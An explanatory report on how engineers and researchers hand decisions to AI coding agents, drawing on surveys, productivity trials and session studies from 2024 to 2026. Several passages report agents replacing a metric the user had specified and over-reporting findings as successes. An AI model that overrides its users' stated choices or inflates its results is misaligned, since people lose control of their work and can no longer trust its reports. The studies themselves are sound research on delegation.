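# How AI researchers and engineers delegate judgment to AI tools: the evidence from 2024 to 2026

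## What it means to delegate a judgment to an AI tool

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read files, write code and run commands, step by step, until it finishes a task. Software engineers use agents to build and repair programs. AI researchers also use them to run experiments, search the literature and analyse results. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 31% of developers reported using agents in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

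A person who hands a task to an AI agent also hands over some of the choices within that task. Many are trivial, like the name of a variable, but others determine whether an experiment measures what the researcher wanted to know. Measuring how much judgment people delegate therefore requires examining which choices the agent makes, rather than counting the code it writes.

### How a session runs

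A session begins when a person types a request, called a prompt. The program sends the prompt to the language model along with standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as a command line or a web search. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's agent Codex, the model then returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the person, which ends the turn.

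Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example from another widely used agent. Asked to "fix the failing tests", Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The person didn't ask for any of these steps individually. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which draws on some 400,000 sessions, reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns and that each prompt sets off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred.

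The person can interrupt the agent or type a correction while it works. Settings control how often the agent must ask for permission. Under strict settings, it asks before every file edit and shell command. Under looser ones, an automatic filter blocks actions it rates as risky and allows the rest. If nobody interrupts, the turn ends when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. So the agent has already judged its own work once by the time the person sees it.

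### Four kinds of decision

An execution decision is a choice about how to do a task, such as which files to change, what code to write or which command to run. A planning decision is a choice about what to do, including which approach to take and what counts as done. Anthropic made this distinction in its study of Claude Code sessions. The study used a classifier, a language model that labels transcripts, to attribute each decision to the person or the agent. An acceptance decision is the choice to use a result, merge it into shared code or believe it. Direction-setting means choosing which problems are worth working on and when to drop one. Practitioners often talk about "research taste", meaning skill in choosing which problems to work on, which approaches to take and which results to trust.

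Setting the standard that a result must meet is part of planning, while judging whether a particular result meets it is acceptance. A person may do one and leave the other to the agent. Permission requests are part of execution, because someone who lets an agent run a command is helping to choose the method. Wu and colleagues separate this approval from review of the finished code because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving a trace in the code.

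To say that an agent "decides" something means only that the model's output fixed one option where others were open.

### Delegation and advice

Delegation means leaving a task or decision to the AI, so that its choice takes effect unless the person steps in. When the AI only advises, the decision is still the person's to make, and it stays open if they do nothing.

Measures of AI use need to distinguish advice from delegation, and some do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking staff at AI companies how AI figured in each high-stakes decision, such as the launch of a training run. Its draft question has separate boxes for AI that generated options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, flagged risks, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant change. In the last case, advice starts to look like delegation. In *Atlas* (Suh,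 Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a computational neuroscientist reports following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out its options with reasons. This is still advice, since the choice stayed open until a person made it, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the neuroscientist agreed with the agent or deferred to it. The way cases are counted can hide this problem altogether. In a survey of research work in *Atria Dawn* (2026), one of the bars for goals that humans selected includes cases where the human picked from AI proposals.

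A person can also delegate a judgment without noticing. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks an agent to control who sees what in a system for reviewing conference papers. The agent returns a long plan, which the developer approves. One line in it hides reviewers' names from authors, so he has chosen single-blind review. He would have wanted double-blind review, which also hides authors' names from reviewers, had the question come up. He formally made every decision in the plan, but this one took effect because he did not step in, so it makes more sense to call it delegated.

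### A worked example

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on a narrower set of data). The new model scores badly on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and she asks an agent to find out why. She delegates lightly if she sets the plan, answers the agent's questions and reads the raw outputs, and heavily if she types one prompt in the evening and reads a summary the next morning.

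| Decision | Kind | Light delegation | Heavy delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the low score deserves investigation at all | Direction-setting | Researcher | Researcher |
| Which explanation to test first: the training data, a bug in training, or the scoring | Planning | Researcher, with a list from the agent as advice | Agent |
| Which files to read and which commands to run | Execution | Agent | Agent |
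| Which rule turns the model's written answers into right and wrong | Looks like execution | Researcher, if the agent raises it | Agent |
| What would count as having found the cause | Planning | Researcher | Agent |
| Whether to believe the explanation | Acceptance | Researcher, from the outputs | Agent first, then the researcher from its summary |
| Whether to merge the agent's fix into the team's evaluation code | Acceptance | Researcher, after reading the change | Researcher, because the tests pass |
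| Whether to retrain the model, fix the test or abandon the project | Direction-setting | Researcher | Researcher, often on the agent's recommendation |

The execution row is the same in both columns, but heavy delegation shifts planning to the tool, and with it much of the basis for acceptance. The researcher keeps the last decision in the table either way, but under heavy delegation she bases it on a summary she did not check. She will probably retrain the model if the summary attributes the problem to the fine-tuning, but will leave the model alone if it attributes the problem to the scoring.

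The fine-tuned models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) appeared to have lost 3.0 percentage points on commonsense questions, and all twelve versions showed the loss. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions but asked for only a letter as the answer, they found a gain of 1.7 points instead and withdrew the claim. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) guards against a related confusion by publishing, next to each accuracy score, how often the scoring program could read an answer.

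### A metric chosen while writing code

The scoring rule is the hard case. An agent picks it while writing a script, in the same step as the file names, and it would appear in a transcript as a few lines of code, yet it can change the result more than the fine-tuning did. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one fixed set of model answers that scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three rules for extracting the answer from the text. In another test, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, three compatible set-ups scored between 75.20% and 77.20%, while a fourth, which looked for the answer letter at the first scored position, scored 21.10%.

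It seems better to classify a decision by what it settles than by when the agent makes it. On that view, choosing a scoring rule is a planning decision, because the rule fixes what the score means. Two competent people could start from the same plan, choose different metrics for good reasons, and report different conclusions. Where that is possible, the plan was incomplete, and whoever picks the metric is completing it. This doesn't turn every execution decision into planning, even though any line of code can change a result. In the interviews by Suh and colleagues, a single incorrect if-statement invalidated one researcher's whole experiment, and another researcher found by accident that an agent had capped a sample at 20 instead of 2,000. Both were mistakes, because what the code should have done was already settled.

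Gaps of this sort are common in data analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate, and ran nearly 5,000 analyses across three datasets. A second AI system screened out the invalid analyses, leaving 3,303. Their results still differed, on one dataset even in whether the effect was positive or negative. The differences came from routine choices such as how many control variables to include. The wording of a prompt can also influence decisions that a person leaves to the AI. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt openly encouraged a search for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible.

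AI tools sometimes override decisions that the user stated in the prompt. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. The systems chose metrics arbitrarily. Their choices shifted with the order in which the task description listed the metrics, and sometimes a system replaced the metric the user had specified. The researchers found no sign that the systems picked metrics to flatter their results. One system was also given a list of twenty benchmarks to choose from, and it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

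People can also delegate the standard of proof without noticing. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents chose a forecasting model and also decided how much evidence they needed before reporting that it would beat a benchmark. On data with nothing to find, all four agents reported success more often than a conventional statistical test would have. Adding one sentence that set a 5% significance level reduced false alarms from the three commercial agents, but also made them miss more real effects. A person could take back this planning decision with one sentence, but only if they knew it had been left to the agents.

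### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys reach many people and can ask about things that no log records, such as how carefully someone read a change before accepting it. But people can't report decisions they didn't notice, and they can misjudge what they did notice. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with it. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's part in important decisions. Poor-quality answers are another problem. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of the 583 submissions they received. One discarded submission had an open-ended answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that an AI tool wrote it.

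Interviews are better at showing how someone missed a decision. All twelve researchers and research engineers who spoke to Suh and colleagues had trouble reconstructing what their agents had chosen and why, and several said they had discovered a choice by luck. Observers can also compare what people believe about their code with what the code does, as Kasibatla and colleagues did with 14 programmers. Participants understood the finished code more accurately when the tool asked them about design decisions than when they worked with an ordinary planning agent. Studies this small can show that silent delegation happens and how, but not how often.

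Usage logs record every action, approval and interruption across thousands or millions of sessions, so researchers can calculate how often each occurs without relying on people's memory. But the logs don't show whether a person studied a command before approving it or pressed a key out of habit. They also start at the first prompt, when someone has usually already chosen the problem, so they mostly don't show how people set the direction of the work.

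Transcripts classified by a model come closest to showing who made each decision. Anthropic uses this method on its own product, and *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) does something similar with coding-agent sessions, using a model to record how far each user directs the agent or simply accepts its output. Classification at this scale is hard to check. More than 90% of the sessions that Anthropic's classifier labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes in the automatic records, but this supports only the activity labels, not the labels for who decided. Anthropic says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. A classifier with a fixed list of decision types will also miss some decisions. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analysis choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered fell outside their list, and at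 least one of those changed a conclusion.

The record of how work was done shows much that the finished product does not. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in AI-run research. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the final paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it had the logs and code.

### The starting point in 2024

Two years earlier, people could delegate less to AI tools. The common ones were Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed, and ChatGPT, which answered questions in a chat window. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* quotes Google's chief executive as saying that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Agents could sometimes resolve a reported problem in a real software project on their own, but for most people an AI tool's output was advice, which had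 no effect until they accepted it.

David Owen of the research group Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, for an hour each, about which parts of their work AI could take over (Owen 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). They thought writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than high-level planning and analyzing results. They disagreed about how formulaic the detailed planning of experiments is. In the terms used above, they expected AI to take over execution first, while humans kept direction-setting and acceptance.

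They differed far more about pace. Two expected that within five years agents would write and run experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The two optimists seem to have been the most accurate, since by 2026 some of the researchers Suh and colleagues interviewed were leaving agents to work on research tasks for more than 19 hours at a stretch.

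The participants' doubts have held up better than most of the forecasts. One participant, quoted in Epoch AI's summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), asked what to conclude when an agent reports that a method from a paper failed, since the method may not work or the agent may have made a mistake. Whether to believe the agent is an acceptance decision, and it comes up more often as agents get faster. Another participant doubted that automated coding would help research much. For work that nobody has done before, the participant said, writing the code yourself and "seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing the research well, because you need to remember those decisions when something later goes wrong.

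## Which tasks engineers hand over and which they keep

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported how the company's staff decide which tasks to give an agent. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and published the results in December. The best models its staff had at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since surpassed both, so the answers describe an early stage of working with agents.

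### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

The interviewees tended to hand over a task if they could check the result quickly, if a mistake would do little harm, or if the task was separate from the rest of the project. They also handed over tasks that bored them. One sent throwaway debugging and research code "straight to Claude" but kept design problems and anything conceptually difficult. Another was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was. On average, survey respondents said 44% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves.

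Engineers also often gave Claude simple tasks in areas they didn't know well. One who didn't know Linux or Git (a program that tracks versions of code) very well left most infrastructure problems to it. This fits poorly with the wish for easy checking, since people are usually worst at checking work they don't understand. They can see whether the result of a simple task runs, but that won't reveal every problem. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", something a talented junior engineer might suggest and only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Some staff used Claude mainly at the edges of their expertise, to save time, while others kept to familiar work so that they could follow everything it did.

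Engineers kept some tasks because delegating them took too long. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem": engineers know a lot about how their team's code works that Claude doesn't have by default, and putting it all into a prompt can take longer than doing the task.

People consistently kept high-level and strategic thinking, along with design decisions that depend on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. They also reported their smallest productivity gains in design and planning. But many said the boundary was shifting, and according to the company's usage logs, people were already using Claude Code for more planning and code design than six months earlier. One engineer compared the change to their use of Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes they knew except for the last mile,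 and finally for the daily commute, trusting that the app had considered every option. They had likewise come to use Claude Code for work they could have done without it.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution about these answers. About half of the respondents were recruited through posts in the company's Slack channels, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so people with strong feelings about Claude are probably overrepresented. The survey wasn't anonymous, and all the participants worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

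### How much could they "fully delegate"?

Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to it. This could mean that they handed over very little judgment, but they may have interpreted "fully delegate" in different ways. Anthropic notes that the phrase could cover only tasks that need no checking, or also tasks that need light oversight.

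Suppose an engineer lets Claude choose an approach, write the code and test it, then spends five minutes reading the change before merging it. Under the strict reading, her review means she hasn't fully delegated the task, though under the looser reading she has. Either way, Claude decided how to plan and carry out the work, and she decided only whether to accept it. The answer is therefore some evidence of how much work people would use with little or no checking, but it doesn't show how many of the choices in the remaining 80% they had already given up.

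The 59% is also hard to interpret because respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Examples included interactive dashboards, small tools and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem. Some of the growth in delegation is work like this, which nobody was doing before, so the agent's choices did not replace a person's.

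### The reasons a year later

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers when they choose to work without an agent. They recruited people through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The 203 respondents lived in 25 countries, though 64% were in the United States. About half were software developers or engineers, and about a third answered as freelance or independent developers. They had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them every day. This group is broader than Anthropic's staff, but it has its own bias because people who had tried agents and given up could not take part.

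Respondents could choose several reasons for working without an agent. The most common was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59%). Others worked alone to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill (51%), or because guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task (38%). The table compares these answers, and the same respondents' reasons for using agents, with the criteria from 2025.

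| Consideration | Anthropic, August 2025 | Wu and colleagues, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Some didn't use Claude for jobs under ten minutes | 59% work alone when that is faster or easier |
| Effort of explaining | The "cold start problem" | 38% work alone when guidance would take more effort than the task |
| Boredom | 44% of Claude-assisted work was work people wouldn't have enjoyed | 64% use agents to offload tedious or repetitive work |
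| Unfamiliar ground | Simple tasks outside one's own knowledge go to Claude | 54% use agents to explore unfamiliar code or technologies |
| Understanding and practice | Some do a task by hand now and then to stay sharp | 51% work alone to understand a problem or practise a skill |
| Stakes | Throwaway code goes to Claude, and people supervise high-stakes work closely | 39% give agents high autonomy in security and compliance work |

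Most of the 2025 criteria still seem to apply. Speed, effort, boredom and unfamiliarity all matter to many people. Practice looks more important than before, although the comparison is loose, since Anthropic drew its criteria from open conversations while Wu and colleagues offered a list of options to tick. In 2025 Anthropic's staff mostly talked about practice as a worry. Supervising Claude takes coding skill, and some feared losing that skill by letting Claude write the code. A year later, half of Wu and colleagues' respondents gave understanding or practice as a reason not to use the agent for a task. In 2024 a researcher made a similar argument to Epoch AI, that writing the code yourself makes you see the decisions in it. Better models won't remove this reason for keeping a task, and may strengthen it, because people get less practice as agents need less correction.

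The kind of task matters less than the 2025 interviews suggest. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For testing, 53% of respondents chose 4 or 5, as did 51% for documentation, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. But respondents used the whole scale for every activity. For example, 12% closely supervised agents in testing, while 13% let them work independently in planning.

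Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Neither explains the remaining 70%. Some of it is presumably noise, and some may come from developers having their own patterns, with one trusting agents on tests and another on documentation. Either way, there is little sign that most developers share a list of safe and unsafe tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task. They add that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it harder to treat risky work differently.

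Of the criteria for handing over a task, low stakes has probably weakened the most. A third of the respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and they were more likely than the others to let agents' actions through without checking them closely. It is harder to tell whether engineers still favor tasks that are easy to check. Wu and colleagues don't report ease of checking among the reasons for working alone, but the high rating for testing is consistent with it, since an agent can often check whether it has succeeded at that task.

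### Tasks that developers don't plan to give to AI

Larger surveys can show whether developers outside the AI companies keep similar tasks for themselves. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, respondents said whether they already used AI for each of 13 parts of their work, planned to within three to five years, or didn't plan to. The site reported that 76% didn't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring (putting software into service and watching how it runs), 69% for project planning and 59% for committing and reviewing code.

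These percentages overstate the resistance because they cover only the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task. If we count the answers in all the categories, the share falls to about 65% for deployment and monitoring, 59% for project planning, 50% for committing and reviewing code, and 24% for writing code. The order of the tasks stays the same, and it suggests that many developers who were happy to get code from AI wanted to keep it away from decisions about what to build and what to release. But most respondents didn't yet use agents in 2025, so they were probably picturing a chat window or autocomplete when they answered.

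Some of the worries behind those answers have since eased. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) polled 1,100 people in April 2026. The share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy had fallen from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed about security had fallen from 56% to 44%. Software architects, whose job is largely design, were more likely to use agents daily (52%) than full-stack developers (40%) or academic researchers (28%). The architects' figure doesn't fit the idea that engineers keep agents out of design work, though architects may use them for other parts of the job. Even so, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended.

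Neither survey used a random sample. As Our World in Data points out, frequent Stack Overflow visitors are more likely to see its annual survey. For the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses, the site also changed its question about AI use from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents in a person's role at work. The new wording could explain part of any change in the overall figure between 2025 and 2026.

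Stack Overflow's figures also don't show why someone refuses. A developer might not plan to use AI for deployment because they want to make the decision themselves, or because no tool they have tried was good enough. Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these reasons in *AI Where It Matters*. They emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers in July 2025 and kept 860 valid responses. Each respondent rated the tasks in up to three categories of work by how much the task mattered, how far it was part of who they were professionally, how responsible they felt for the outcome and how demanding it was. They also rated how open they were to AI help with each task and how often they already used AI for it.

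These developers wanted more help from AI with deployment, environment setup and system monitoring than they were getting. They held back because they didn't trust the tools, and they wanted a person to approve anything that touched live systems. One wrote that there should be "no auto-deploys, no direct live changes". If Stack Overflow's respondents felt the same way, many of those who ruled out AI for deployment might accept an agent that prepares a release and waits for approval.

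The developers didn't use AI much for system design and requirements, nor did they especially want to. They said these decisions need long experience and knowledge of the business, and one complained that AI tends towards old, familiar designs. They also wanted people to set strategy and mentor new colleagues. In planning, they mostly used AI for logistics, such as summarising meetings and scheduling follow-ups.

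Respondents were also less open to AI support for tasks they identified with more strongly, yet they used AI more on those tasks. Nearly all (97%) identified with coding, compared with 31% for documentation. Choudhuri and colleagues attribute this pattern to people using AI to extend their craft while resisting the idea of handing it over. Both effects are medium-sized by the study's scale, and they are a reason not to treat heavy use of AI on a task as willingness to delegate it.

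The same split is even clearer when engineers are responsible for the outcome. They seem to take more advice from AI but delegate less to it, at least in what they say they would accept. Anthropic's interviewees said they gave Claude low-stakes work, but developers at Microsoft used AI somewhat more where they would take the blame for a failure, often as a second check, while insisting on making the final decision. One would not delegate the final code review because "my approval puts my name on it". Wu and colleagues describe another survey, of 448 Microsoft developers, in which people accepted less autonomy from AI when they were responsible for the outcome.

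The Microsoft researchers' wording may have made the limits look firmer than they are. *AI Where It Matters* drew partly on open questions. The researchers asked "What aspects do you not want AI to handle" and then requested reasons, according to *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a second analysis of the same survey. A question like this invites people to name something even if they have no strong objection. A later project, described in *What Should I Do?* (2026), turned the answers into guidelines and checked them with 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. Some of these guidelines pair a use of AI with a requirement for it, which is closer to how respondents talked about deployment than a list of forbidden tasks would be.

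*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a study of 22 participants, found similar preferences. The task they most wanted AI to do was generate tests, followed by finding the root causes of problems and looking for defects in code. They were also glad to have AI look for vulnerabilities, but none chose managing policies or permissions.

### Do people judge well what to delegate?

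All of these criteria depend on people's estimates. The most common reason for keeping a task, that it would be faster to do alone, depends on an estimate of time. Experienced developers got this badly wrong in an early-2025 trial that Wu and colleagues cite. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, ran the trial with 16 developers and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed real tasks, mostly of up to two hours, from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

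The tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The result is relevant to delegation because developers in the AI-allowed group could choose when to use AI. If they had always known when it would slow them down, they would have skipped it in those cases and lost no time on average. They skipped it in only about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks for which the researchers had labelled screen recordings. So the slowdown came from their choices about when to use the tools as well as from the tools themselves.

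The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time they took. Their forecasts for each task correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and developers said that AI lacked the unwritten knowledge people had built up around these large, old projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

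Bad judgment may not explain all of this, for two reasons. Some developers said the experiment had led them to use AI more than usual, though those who reported normal use slowed down by a similar amount. Others found working with AI easier and may have been content to take longer as a result, but Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on this unclear. If this is true, these developers misjudged their speed but may still have delegated the tasks they preferred not to do by hand.

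In its own study, Anthropic replied that the conditions in which METR's developers lost time, such as large, complex code and a lot of tacit knowledge, closely match those in which its own staff said they don't use Claude. Anthropic suggested that its staff may have learned to choose tasks well, which would help explain why they reported being 50% more productive. It also cited a 67% rise in merged code changes per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code.

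This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's data can't confirm it. The staff reported their own productivity, a kind of judgment the trial found unreliable. Counts of merged changes are more objective, but Becker and colleagues warn that people can split the same work into more pieces when they use AI. Anthropic's survey also contains some evidence against the explanation. Most people reported saving time, but some said they spent significantly more time on tasks they did with Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up its code. So at least some of the staff were delegating tasks that took longer with Claude, evidently because they had other reasons to delegate them or hadn't learned not to.

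### METR's follow-up

The 19% figure comes from a trial of early-2025 tools. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Neither estimate rules out no effect, since the range is from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

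METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers ran agents in the background while they did other work, so it was impossible to tell exactly how long a task had taken.

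METR called its data very weak evidence for the size of any gain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more definite about the direction, and says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. The problem with the trial is also evidence about delegation, because it shows that by late 2025 many developers had a class of tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, even when paid.

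The follow-up also gives some evidence of whether developers could pick the right tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD reanalysed the data and estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the coin toss, that AI would make a large difference. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help. But it is only one reanalysis of a trial whose most promising tasks are missing, so the difference could be larger or smaller.

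### Fast tasks and valuable tasks

Even a correct estimate of time saved doesn't show whether a task was worth giving to an agent. Because AI can make a data dashboard quick to build, a researcher may build one that adds little to the project. If it would have taken a week by hand, it still counts as a huge gain in speed. To examine this difference, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked how much faster AI made them at their tasks and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work.

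The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR put the question. METR had expected a gap, reasoning that people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them faster to do, and was surprised that it wasn't larger. Some of the 27% of Claude-assisted work that Anthropic's staff would not otherwise have done was probably less valuable work of this kind. Delegating it can still be reasonable, but people who choose tasks by how much time AI saves may end up doing what agents do quickly rather than what their project needs.

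The size of these gains is doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on at least two questions. It could find public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Looking back, respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The respondents were not the developers in that trial and did different work, so they may be right, but METR notes that their estimate is close to the speedup those developers had wrongly believed they were getting.

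METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they know about the earlier trial. But they may have corrected too far, or they may have fewer tasks worth handing over.

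## Who decides the plan and who decides the method

A developer who asks an agent for a login page can describe every screen or leave the design to the agent. The task is the same, but she delegates much more judgment in the second case. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic tried to measure that difference by counting the decisions in each session and recording who made them.

### How Anthropic counted decisions

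The roughly 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people and ran from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session's transcript, listed every meaningful decision, and classified each one as planning or execution. Choosing a programming language counted as execution. The model then attributed each decision to the person or to Claude, which gave the person's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions in each session.

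Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that reports which products are running low, and defines "low" as fewer than ten units. Claude writes it in Python and has it email the report every morning, which the owner didn't ask for. A model following these instructions would probably list at least four decisions. The owner made two planning decisions, to have the report and to set the threshold at ten units. Claude made a third planning decision, to email the report daily, and one execution decision, to use Python.

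That is close to the average across all sessions, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This is a fair description of the average, but it leaves out the other 30% of planning decisions, which the model classified as Claude's. Only 14% of sessions were mainly for planning a change or understanding existing software, so many of these decisions must have come up while people were building or fixing something.

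Anthropic also found that Claude took around ten actions after each prompt on average. The average was about eight in sessions where the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The longer runs may occur because someone who sets only a broad goal has less reason to come back after each step. But a longer run also gives Claude more chances to make planning decisions, so the cause could go the other way.

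### Why the overall share misleads

If the two shares were combined into one figure for how much people decide, that figure could fall just because agents are writing more code. Take a session with 10 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions. At the average shares, the person makes 7 of the planning decisions and 4 of the execution decisions, or 11 of 30, which is 37%. If the program were larger and the same plan took 90 execution decisions, she would make 7 + 18 = 25 decisions out of 100, or 25%. Her overall share would be about a third lower, although she still makes 7 of the 10 planning decisions.

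The planning share has a similar problem, because it counts every session equally, however many planning decisions each contains. Suppose a person makes all 5 planning decisions in one session and 8 of 20 in another. Her shares are 100% and 40%, which average to 70%, but she made only 13 of the 25 decisions, or 52%. If Claude tends to make a larger share of the planning decisions in sessions that have more of them, people make less than 70% of all the planning decisions in the data.

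Counting decisions also gives each one the same weight. A researcher might make seven planning decisions for an experiment, including the choice of model and dataset, and leave three to the agent. If one of those three is the rule for scoring answers, it could affect the result more than the seven she made.

### Experts get more work from each instruction

Anthropic found that Claude did more work per prompt for people who knew the subject well. In a typical novice session, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Claude rated each person's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert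 if she can say exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce.

Most of that gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the person's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions and 13% more output for each step up the scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, whereas the raw figures more than double for actions and quintuple for output. The result is also partly circular, because precise directions raise the expertise rating and give Claude more to do.

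A person can get more work from a prompt without delegating more judgment. The accountant's agent can run for a long time because she has already made the important decisions. But Claude's longest runs came in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions itself. We can therefore infer little about who planned the work from the length of a run.

Sessions rated novice also succeeded less often. They met the study's strictest standard, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic suggests watching this gap because, if it narrows, models may be starting to provide the judgment that now comes from users.

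### What the count leaves out

The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges prompts with Claude. It leaves out non-interactive use, such as a script that starts an agent every night, though Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Nobody can answer questions during such a run, so the agent has to decide whatever its instructions left open. People probably do a smaller share of the planning across all use than in these sessions, though someone who automates a job may have planned it with unusual care.

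A model reading a transcript also can't list decisions that left no trace in it. If a team argues about a design for a week and then types one instruction, the transcript omits most of the team's planning, and the count understates what people decided. The count can also understate what the agent decided. The agent may drop incomplete rows from a dataset without comment, and the model reading the transcript may miss that choice or file it under "what code to write", which counts as execution. But dropping those rows can change what a result means, and in that case the choice is better classed as planning. For research code, Claude's real share of planning may therefore be higher than 30%.

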